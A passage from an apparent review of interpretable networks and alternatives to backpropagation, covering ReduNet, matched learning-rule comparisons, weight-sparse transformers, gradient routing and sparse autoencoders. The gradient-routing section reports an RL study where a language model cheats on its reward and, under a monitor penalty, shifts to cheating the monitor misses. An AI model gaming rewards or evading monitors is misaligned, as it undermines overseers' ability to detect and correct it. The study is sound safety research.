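The matrices E and C_j come directly from the features of the training examples. E is α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹, where α = n/(mε²), and C_j has the same form but uses only the examples in class j. The computer then passes the examples through the layer and uses their new features to calculate the next layer.

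Suppose one class starts at (1, 0) and the other at (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away. With a suitable step size, expansion adds (0.30, −0.13) to the first class and compression subtracts (0.20, 0). The result is (1.10, −0.13), or (0.99, −0.11) after scaling. The other class moves in the opposite direction, and further layers continue the process:

| Layers | Angle between the classes | Rate reduction |
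|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53° | 0.298 |
| 1 | 66° | 0.370 |
| 2 | 75° | 0.403 |
| 3 | 81° | 0.416 |
| 5 | 87° | 0.423 |

The class of a new image is unknown, so the network has to estimate the probabilities π_j. The vector C_j z is short when z lies close to the subspace of class j. A softmax function turns these lengths into probabilities, which makes the layer nonlinear.

ReduNet follows a local-objective rule, as defined in the first section. All its layers share the same objective, but each improves it using only its own features and the labels. Depth also has a clear meaning, because each layer is one step in improving the objective. Designers can stop adding layers when further steps no longer help.

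### ReduNet's accuracy and its successor

The results below are for MNIST and are now mainly of historical interest.

| How the weights were set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calculated layer by layer from 500 images | 89.8% |
| Backpropagation from random weights, all training images | 93.2% |
| Backpropagation from the calculated weights, all training images | 97.8% |

This comparison is not matched, because the networks trained with backpropagation used all 60,000 training images, had an additional output layer and minimised the usual classification loss. But 89.8% is low for MNIST, where even logistic regression reached 91.9% in the tests by Makkeh and colleagues.

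Training the calculated network with backpropagation added 8 points to its score but made it harder to interpret. The training moves the matrices away from the values that the formulas gave them, so a layer is no longer guaranteed to expand the dataset and compress the classes. An observer would have to check whether it still does.

Chan and colleagues also tested the objective separately from the construction, by using backpropagation to maximise rate reduction in an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% when trained with the usual loss. When they replaced half of the training labels with random ones, the accuracies were 84.3% and 60.3% respectively. The classes formed clear subspaces, and images that shared a direction within a class looked alike. Backpropagation can therefore produce this kind of organised representation with a suitable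 objective. But as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the ResNet itself remains uninterpretable, whereas every operation in ReduNet has a stated purpose.

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) extends the approach to a transformer-like network called CRATE and adds a preference for sparse features to the objective. The paper's longer version explains that each layer corresponds to one step of an algorithm that alternates between two parts of this objective. One part of the layer, which resembles attention, compresses the tokens towards a set of subspaces. The other, which replaces the usual feedforward block, makes the result sparse.

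The derivation determines the form of each operation, but CRATE learns its weights, including the subspaces, by backpropagation. It keeps ReduNet's interpretable design without its alternative to backpropagation. The first version of the paper reports strong performance on ImageNet, though matching the best transformers was not a goal. Researchers can measure whether each trained layer actually improves the objective, but they still have to find out what the learned subspaces represent.

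### Explaining single decisions

A Recursive Feature Machine shows which input directions are important, and ReduNet shows the purpose of every layer. This information is mainly about the model as a whole, but a person affected by a decision usually wants to know what led to that particular decision.

The matrix in a Recursive Feature Machine is an average over many examples. To explain a single prediction, one can use the gradient at that point, which shows how small changes to each input would alter the prediction. One can also list the training examples that contributed most to a kernel machine's prediction. This list is helpful if a few similar examples dominate, but with 60,000 examples, the prediction may be the sum of thousands of positive and negative contributions that largely cancel.

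For a single image, ReduNet's estimated class probabilities show at which layer the image moved towards one class or another. Like the class scores between NoProp's blocks, they don't show which part of the image was responsible. Individual features also needn't match concepts people can name, because rotating all the features together leaves the rate reduction unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour neurons that each represent one concept.

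### Could either method scale to language?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped their approach might eventually reduce the cost of training large language models. The main obstacle is that their machine learns only one set of input directions, comparable to the first layer of a network. Language models build features over many layers, because the meaning of a word depends on its context.

*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deeper version, in which each layer reweights its input with the matrix and then applies an untrained random transformation. The directions that matter in later layers therefore combine randomly mixed features, which makes them harder to name than columns in a table.

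ReduNet has a different problem, since every layer needs a compression matrix for each class. Treating each possible next token as a class, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 features, would require 50 billion numbers per layer unless designers found a more compact form. No one appears to have trained a competitive language model with either method.

Researchers have instead used Recursive Feature Machines to study existing models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies them to the internal activity of AI models to find directions that correspond to particular concepts. They are useful for this because they can detect a concept that depends on several directions at once, which a linear probe would miss.

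## Experiments that change only the learning rule

ReduNet and Recursive Feature Machines replace both the model and the learning rule, so we can't tell from their results which replacement matters. Matched comparisons change only the learning rule, so they can isolate its effect. In 2026, researchers used them to study accuracy, compute use, compression and similarity to the human brain.

### What has to stay the same

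A matched comparison should use the same architecture, data, evaluation and starting weights for each learning rule. The starting weights matter because some rules barely change them. The comparison should also tune each rule equally, since a rule whose settings were the best of 80 attempts will tend to look better than one whose settings were the best of only ten.

Accuracy is harder to hold fixed because it results from training and experimenters can't set it directly. Suppose one network recognises aeroplanes only by the blue sky around them, while another uses the sky, wings and engines. The first network has fewer features to name only because it has learned less. Experimenters could stop training the stronger network early or make it smaller until the accuracies match, but either change introduces a new difference. A safer method is to vary the size and training time of both networks,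 then compare how interpretable they are at each level of accuracy.

### Accuracy on images and time series

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early comparison, tested feedback alignment and versions of target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. Many of these rules did well on MNIST but fell far behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kerjan and colleagues have since come within 1.5 points of backpropagation on ImageNet with equilibrium propagation. On language, Dust still trails backpropagation when both use good optimizers.

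Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification*, tested direct feedback alignment, NoProp and direct random target projection on 112 datasets of labelled sequences, such as heartbeats and sensor readings. The last rule sends each hidden layer a random projection of the correct label instead of the output error, so a layer can update before the network has produced an answer.

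The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of a network's labels for a class that are correct with the share of the class's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. InceptionTime is a group of deep networks trained with backpropagation. ROCKET applies thousands of fixed random filters and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs.

| Method | Average F1 | Training time per dataset |
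|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.76 | 15 s |
| Direct random target projection | 0.78 | 21 s |
| NoProp | 0.79 | 500 s |
| ROCKET | 0.83 | 4 s |
| InceptionTime | 0.84 | 4,068 s |

ROCKET beat all three rules on both measures without training any filters. The gap to InceptionTime tended to be larger on datasets where sequences of the same class differed more from one another. These gaps don't isolate the learning rule, because ROCKET and InceptionTime also have different architectures from the other three, and the InceptionTime scores come from its developers' published results on a single split of the data.

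Kapš and colleagues also trained each of their three architectures with backpropagation to get a matched comparison of cost. The next table shows how the cost changed when they used the alternative rule instead.

| Rule | Arithmetic operations | Training time | Energy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | same | +10% | +2% | +2% |
| Direct random target projection | −33% | +10% | −5% | −7% |
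| NoProp | same | +48% | −20% | −38% |

Direct random target projection needs a third fewer operations than backpropagation because it never passes an error from layer to layer. This saved little energy and, on average, no time, since standard software runs backpropagation very efficiently. It was faster only on sequences longer than about 700 steps. NoProp saved the most memory because it never stores the activity of all its blocks at once.

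### Did the filters learn anything?

Kapš and colleagues used the same pairs of networks to test whether each rule trains useful filters. The networks normally pass every filter's response at every time step to the classifier. For this test, they passed only each filter's average response over time. If a filter has learned to detect a sharp spike, its average can still show that a spike occurred. A random filter responds a little to many things, so its average carries less information, and the classifier depends more on the response at each time step.

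Averaging can also hurt a well-trained network, so the test compares the change in F1 under each rule with the change under backpropagation in the same architecture:

| Rule | Change under this rule | Change under backpropagation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.226 | −0.201 | −0.025 |
| Direct random target projection | −0.101 | −0.046 | −0.055 |
| NoProp | +0.007 | −0.006 | +0.013 |

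The result for direct random target projection suggests that its filters stayed close to random. NoProp's filters seem to have learned something, which is unsurprising because backpropagation trains them within each block.

The first row provides little evidence about how direct feedback alignment trains filters, because both networks in that pair kept their filters frozen at random values. The search for good settings provides stronger evidence, because it included trained filters as an option and the best of its 80 trials left them frozen. This result fits the earlier explanation that convolutional layers are too constrained to align with random feedback.

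The filters in two of these three kinds of network would probably be poor subjects for interpretation, like the useless blocks that Hao and colleagues found. The pooling test can reveal this before anyone tries to label the filters, but it doesn't show what a trained filter detects.

### Identifying the rule from a network's activity

Learning rules leave measurable traces in the networks they train. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained many networks, each with one of four learning rules, and recorded summary statistics of their weights and activity during training. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from these statistics. The classifiers could tell the rules apart, even in architectures they had not been trained on. Activity statistics were more reliable than weight statistics when the measurements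 were noisy or covered only some of the neurons.

Neuroscientists could use this approach to test theories of how the brain learns. It is less useful for studying interpretability, because a learning rule can change how widely activity varies without changing what any neuron represents. Two of the four rules were ordinary backpropagation with different optimizers, so even a clear trace of the learning rule may not come from a different way of assigning credit.

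### Compression under a Hebbian rule

In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) compared a Hebbian rule with backpropagation and a form of target propagation. The Hebbian rule is a version of Oja's for whole layers, in which weights and activities can't be negative. The networks classified short video clips from three datasets with 28, 30 and 100 classes. Their inputs were embeddings from existing image and sound models that stayed fixed, so only the layers above those models differed.

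The networks had one or five hidden layers, each as wide as the input (768 neurons for sound or images alone, 1,536 for both). After 500 passes through the data, Inoue and colleagues removed the weakest connections where necessary so that every network kept about 10% of its connections.

They then froze each network and trained a small module to compress its last hidden layer into a noisy code Z while keeping what it needed to predict the class. Their measure, the task-information cost, is

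cost = I(Z; H) / I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, H is the activity of the last hidden layer, and Y is the correct class. If the code keeps 12 bits about the hidden layer but only 3 bits about the class, the cost is 4. A cost near 1 means that the code keeps almost nothing irrelevant to the class.

In the main comparisons, the Hebbian networks had a lower cost than equally sparse networks trained with backpropagation or target propagation. Their accuracy was comparable in several settings and slightly lower on some datasets. But when Inoue and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer using backpropagation and prohibited negative values, the cost was in a similar range to that of the Hebbian networks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from prohibiting negative values rather than from the learning rule.

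The comparison with unconstrained backpropagation also changes more than the learning rule. The backpropagation networks used different input scaling, a different activation function and much smaller batches of examples. Most of their connections were removed only after training, whereas the Hebbian rule tends to produce sparse weights as it learns. The experiment measured accuracy to check that the networks still worked, but did not match it between them.

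Even a perfectly matched result would not show that the neurons were easier to interpret. Suppose a layer has to distinguish 100 equally common classes. It could use 100 neurons, one for each class, or seven on-off neurons, with a different pattern for each class. Both layers carry exactly the information needed to identify the class, so an ideal code would have a cost of 1 in both cases. But each neuron in the first layer can be labeled with its class, while each neuron in the second responds to dozens of classes that may have nothing in common.

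### Comparisons with the human brain

In a series of 2026 papers, the independent researcher Nils Leutenegger asks which learning rule produces the most brain-like network. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained one small convolutional architecture on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. For that rule and predictive coding, backpropagation still trained the final layers.

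The brain data came from three people who looked at 720 photographs of objects in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. To compare a network with a brain area, the method measures how differently each responds to every pair of images. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. Suppose the differences for cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 in the network and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in the brain area. The pairs are in the same order in both sets, so the score is 1. Unrelated orders give a score near 0.

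The original analysis contained a software error. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity using its average and spread. During testing, a network should use values stored during training, but the command to switch to those values had no effect on the predictive coding and spike-timing networks, which kept recalculating them from the test images. The table shows the scores for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, before and after Leutenegger fixed the error and retrained the networks. The accuracies are for one repaired network per rule.

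| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 score with the error | V1 score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Leutenegger (2026) used the same faulty code to follow the networks through training in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, and claimed that predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity preserved much more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did. Leutenegger withdrew this claim in a correction in August 2026. The error had made predictive coding appear to leave the V1 score unchanged. With the code fixed, the score fell during training by 0.040 under predictive coding and 0.031 under backpropagation.

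The repaired result is also weak evidence about predictive coding. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that, in one set of networks, predictive coding changed the first layer's weights by 2.1% and did not change the third layer's, while backpropagation changed the same layers' weights by 29.4% and 119.2%. The predictive coding network had hardly learned any new filters, so its lower V1 score probably comes from the stored normalisation values, although Leutenegger did not test this directly.

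The untrained network's advantage also disappeared when the test images were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training, rather than 224. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traces the advantage to how the analysis normalises brain responses and network activity. Of 28 distinct ways to analyse the original brain data, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation, and 14 were inconclusive.

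The same paper also fitted a weighted sum of network features to the response at each point in V1. With this method, the network trained with backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network and those trained with all three alternative rules. In a second dataset, it beat the untrained network in all eight people. But a simple description of each image's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks.

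### Why similarity to the brain is not interpretability

A high similarity score means that a network and a brain area tend to treat the same pairs of images as alike. It doesn't show what any neuron in the network represents. If researchers understood the brain area completely, a close match might help them understand the network, but the scores here were far too low for that.

For V1, Leutenegger found that the average brightness of each image, a single number, had a similarity score of 0.054, almost the same as the untrained network's 0.053. The scores are this close even though average brightness is easy to understand and the untrained network's filters are random.

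The same kind of software error could also mislead interpretability research. Methods that label a neuron by the images that activate it most also rely on recorded activity, so normalising that activity incorrectly could make learning rules appear to differ when they don't.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have applied one measure of interpretability to networks of equal accuracy trained by different rules. Inoue and colleagues came closest. They compared several rules using equal layer sizes and a single measure, but they measured compression, not interpretability. The picture networks of Kumar and colleagues had almost identical outputs but differed in much more than the learning rule.

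Suitable pairs of networks already exist. Belilovsky and colleagues trained VGG-11 on ImageNet both layer by layer and with backpropagation, and the accuracies differed by 0.3 points. A researcher could describe a random sample of neurons in each network, then score the network by how well the descriptions predict responses to new images. The two ImageNet networks of Kerjan and colleagues would be a useful control, because equilibrium propagation estimates backpropagation's gradient and the two should therefore score about the same. If the layer-by-layer network scored clearly higher than the backpropagation network while the control pair did not differ, that would be good evidence that local objectives make neurons easier to interpret.

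## Interpretable networks trained with backpropagation

Alternative learning rules usually reduce accuracy, so they are worth using for interpretability only if they offer something backpropagation cannot. CRATE learns its weights by backpropagation, even though the purpose of every layer is fixed by design. Three other approaches are stronger competitors to alternative rules. Weight-sparse transformers restrict a network's connections, gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data, and sparse autoencoders split a trained network's activity into features.

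### Transformers with mostly zero weights

An ordinary transformer can spread one concept over many neurons because each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues from OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough.

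To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch, then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts left on as possible. A part that is switched off stays at its average activity, so it carries no information about the input. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

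In a sparse model and a dense one with the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the token that activated the first neuron and copies the second neuron's value from it.
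3. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which did fail on long lists. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence that a computation is interpretable than a plausible diagram is. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

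Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts of the model that also did other things. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently but cannot easily skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to match the most capable ones, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

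A less compute-intensive use of sparse models might be to explain existing models. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and a dense model's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

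### Can a person understand a single weight?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on a broad sample of text. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

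They then tested the rule on new text. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If they restore the weight only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.002 above normal, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If they restore it only where the rule does not apply, the loss is 0.009 above normal, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens do not count, which excludes overly vague descriptions.

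| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse transformer from OpenAI, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse transformer, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense transformer with the same architecture, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, where sparsity raised the pass rate about sixfold. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

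### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) keep backpropagation but choose which parts of the network each example can change. During the backward pass, they multiply the gradient at chosen points by a mask, usually 1 to let it through or 0 to block it. The forward pass stays the same, so every part still contributes to the output.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two blocks, A and B. Each block has one weight for English input and one for Spanish, all starting at zero, and the correct output is always 1. Under ordinary backpropagation, the blocks receive the same gradients, so each learns to produce half of the output for both languages. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask, which is 1 for A and 0 for B on English examples and the reverse on Spanish examples.

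| Training | Block A (English, Spanish) | Block B (English, Spanish) | English output without B | Spanish output without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient routing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both complete networks give the correct answers. After routing, however, an observer knows where each language is and can remove Spanish by deleting B.

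Not all the data needs labels. If B's Spanish weight has already reached 0.9, an unlabelled Spanish example leaves an error of only 0.1. Splitting that correction between the blocks adds 0.05 to A. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and propose that it explains why routing a few examples can localise a wider capability.

They first tested routing on an autoencoder that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that favoured sparse codes. A new decoder with access only to the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the activity of the middle layers. Increasing that number made the model write about California.

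The words most closely associated with that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had not been routed. This spread to related words is useful for removing a broad capability, but it makes the designer's label only approximate, because training determines how far the concept extends from the starting point the designer chose.

The results were less clear in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small region of the model and then deleted it. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on general text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. The intended difference appeared only after they briefly retrained the model on general text and two biology examples, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on general text.

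### Later tests of routing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the weight updates themselves and by switching off the reserved region on examples known to be unrelated. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology by deleting the reserved region. At any level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on data filtered to remove biology articles. Routing slowed general learning by 6%.

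The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain ordinary performance, compared with 13 million when a standard method was used to suppress the knowledge after training. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased. That trend is encouraging, but the models were very small.

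*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can encourage cheating. The researchers added two groups of neurons to an existing language model with 8 billion parameters. A monitor could recognise only one kind of cheating. When it flagged an attempt, only one of the groups learned from it, and they deleted that group after training.

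With routing, the final model almost never cheated in any way. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead stopped the kind of cheating the monitor could recognise, but the model cheated in another way about 26% of the time. A control with the same added neurons and the same deletion, but no routing, still cheated about 22% of the time. This control isolates the effect of directing credit, so it is some of the best evidence that credit assignment can change how a network is organised. In a related test, a model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on examples that included cheating did not learn to cheat.

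Gradient routing resembles the modulo routing in error diffusion, in that labels decide which neurons learn from which errors, though gradient routing keeps the accurate gradient. But knowing where a capability is does not explain how that part of the network works, and designers have to decide in advance which capabilities to localise. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can also trace capabilities to particular attention heads after ordinary training, so routing is not always necessary for finding them.

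### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to describe another network's activity. It turns a list of activities x into a longer list a, in which few entries are active, and then reconstructs x from a. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the standard objective as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i

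where x̂ is the reconstruction, the a_i are never negative, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A common alternative, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

The penalty can separate features in superposition. In the first section, two neurons represented three features by using directions 120 degrees apart. When the second feature is active, the neurons' activities are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three original directions needs one entry of 1 to reconstruct these activities, so the sum in the penalty is 1. One that uses the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. The objective therefore favours the original directions.

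Sparse autoencoders don't change the model they explain, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Researchers have trained them on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are far larger than any network trained with the local rules discussed so far. The autoencoders recover features from the model's representations, but researchers still have to work out how those features combine to produce an answer.

### Do the features reproduce?

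If an autoencoder finds the features a model really uses, it should find the same ones when retrained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on little data with references trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the small-data versions reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference.

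These figures measure the effect of having less data, and two runs on the same data might produce more similar features. But Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts also learned substantially different features. Other studies they cite are more reassuring, finding that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and that the features span similar spaces across runs. Autoencoders may therefore capture the same important directions overall but divide them into individual features differently.

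A feature can be easy to describe even if another training run would not find it. When a language model described the features and predicted their activity on new text, autoencoders trained on less data often scored higher than the reference autoencoder.

### What counts as monosemantic?

Researchers also disagree about how to measure monosemanticity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) examined a popular score that measures how similar the embeddings are for images that activate the same neuron. The score depended heavily on which model produced the embeddings, and was highest with CLIP, lower with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. The average similarity between any two images followed the same order, at 0.52, 0.33 and 0.07, so CLIP makes almost any set of images look coherent. This is another reason to distrust the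 CLIP-based selection of neurons in Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward.

Their own score needs no outside model. For each pair of images that activate a neuron, it divides the number of autoencoder neurons active for both images by the number active for at least one. If one image activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, the result is 3/5. The score agreed well with the older one when the embeddings came from DINOv3. However, a neuron that responded only to the colour red could score badly, because red things such as fire engines and strawberries have little else in common.

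Zhang and colleagues argue that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. A neuron that responds to tigers and cars has two meanings for us, but it may detect one pattern that we have no word for. They also prove a geometric limit on single neurons. A ReLU neuron responds to everything on one side of a boundary, so if kittens, adult cats and lions lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, no single neuron can separate the adult cats from both of the others. Two neurons can do it together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. The limit on single neurons holds however the network learns its weights, so a local learning rule cannot avoid it.

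### Cost and scale

| Method | What it makes interpretable | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | The computation in simple tasks, and some neurons | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Gradient routing | The location of a chosen capability | Labels for some of the data; 6% slower learning on Wikipedia | 0.7 billion parameters from scratch, 32 billion in fine-tuning |
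| Sparse autoencoders | Features in the model's activity | Separate training, usually on hundreds of millions of tokens or more | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet |

Weight-sparse transformers give the fullest explanations but require a lot of compute. A local learning rule with a modest accuracy gap would be an attractive alternative if it produced equally small circuits, but no one seems to have shown that any does. The case for local rules is weaker against gradient routing and sparse autoencoders, which need less compute and already work on much larger models.

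### Can training work around the constraints?

Supporters of local learning can reply that adding a constraint to a global loss is unreliable, because training may satisfy the constraint without producing the intended structure. The cheating that continued under a reward penalty is a clear example. Similarly, superposition returned in earlier attempts to encourage interpretable activations. Even in weight-sparse transformers, where the limit on connections is absolute, some concepts remain spread over several neurons.

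*ConwayNet* (2026) adds a fixed rule, inspired by the Game of Life, that switches neurons on or off according to the activity around them. Backpropagation could not change the rule, but it trained a deep network largely by moving each layer's activity to where the rule in the layer above would have the desired effect. When the researchers blocked this route, one network still reached 94.1% accuracy, but its classifier weights became less coherent. In this case, adapting to the fixed rule seems to have helped make the weights coherent.

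Any objective that training optimises can have an unintended solution, so the objection also applies to local objectives. Forward-Forward, for example, needs normalisation to stop each layer from copying the one before it. In the cheating experiment, it helped to stop optimising against the monitor and use it only to direct the gradient, which did not require a local objective.

### Are explanations made after training faithful?

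Supporters of local learning have a better case when they object that an explanation found after training may not describe what the network does. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about circuits built from autoencoder features, since these circuits may partly reflect the method used to find them. Because match rates between autoencoders are low, it is risky to treat the features found by any one autoencoder as the model's own.

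Sparse training reduces this risk but does not remove it. Deleting a circuit found by Gao and colleagues severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. But they tested the circuits by holding all other parts at their average activity. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which those other parts take values from unrelated text and parts with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable.

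A local objective does not avoid this problem, because it does not determine what each neuron learns to detect. The descriptions of neurons in Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward, for example, were also made after training. Locally trained networks therefore need the same tests of faithfulness as networks trained with backpropagation.
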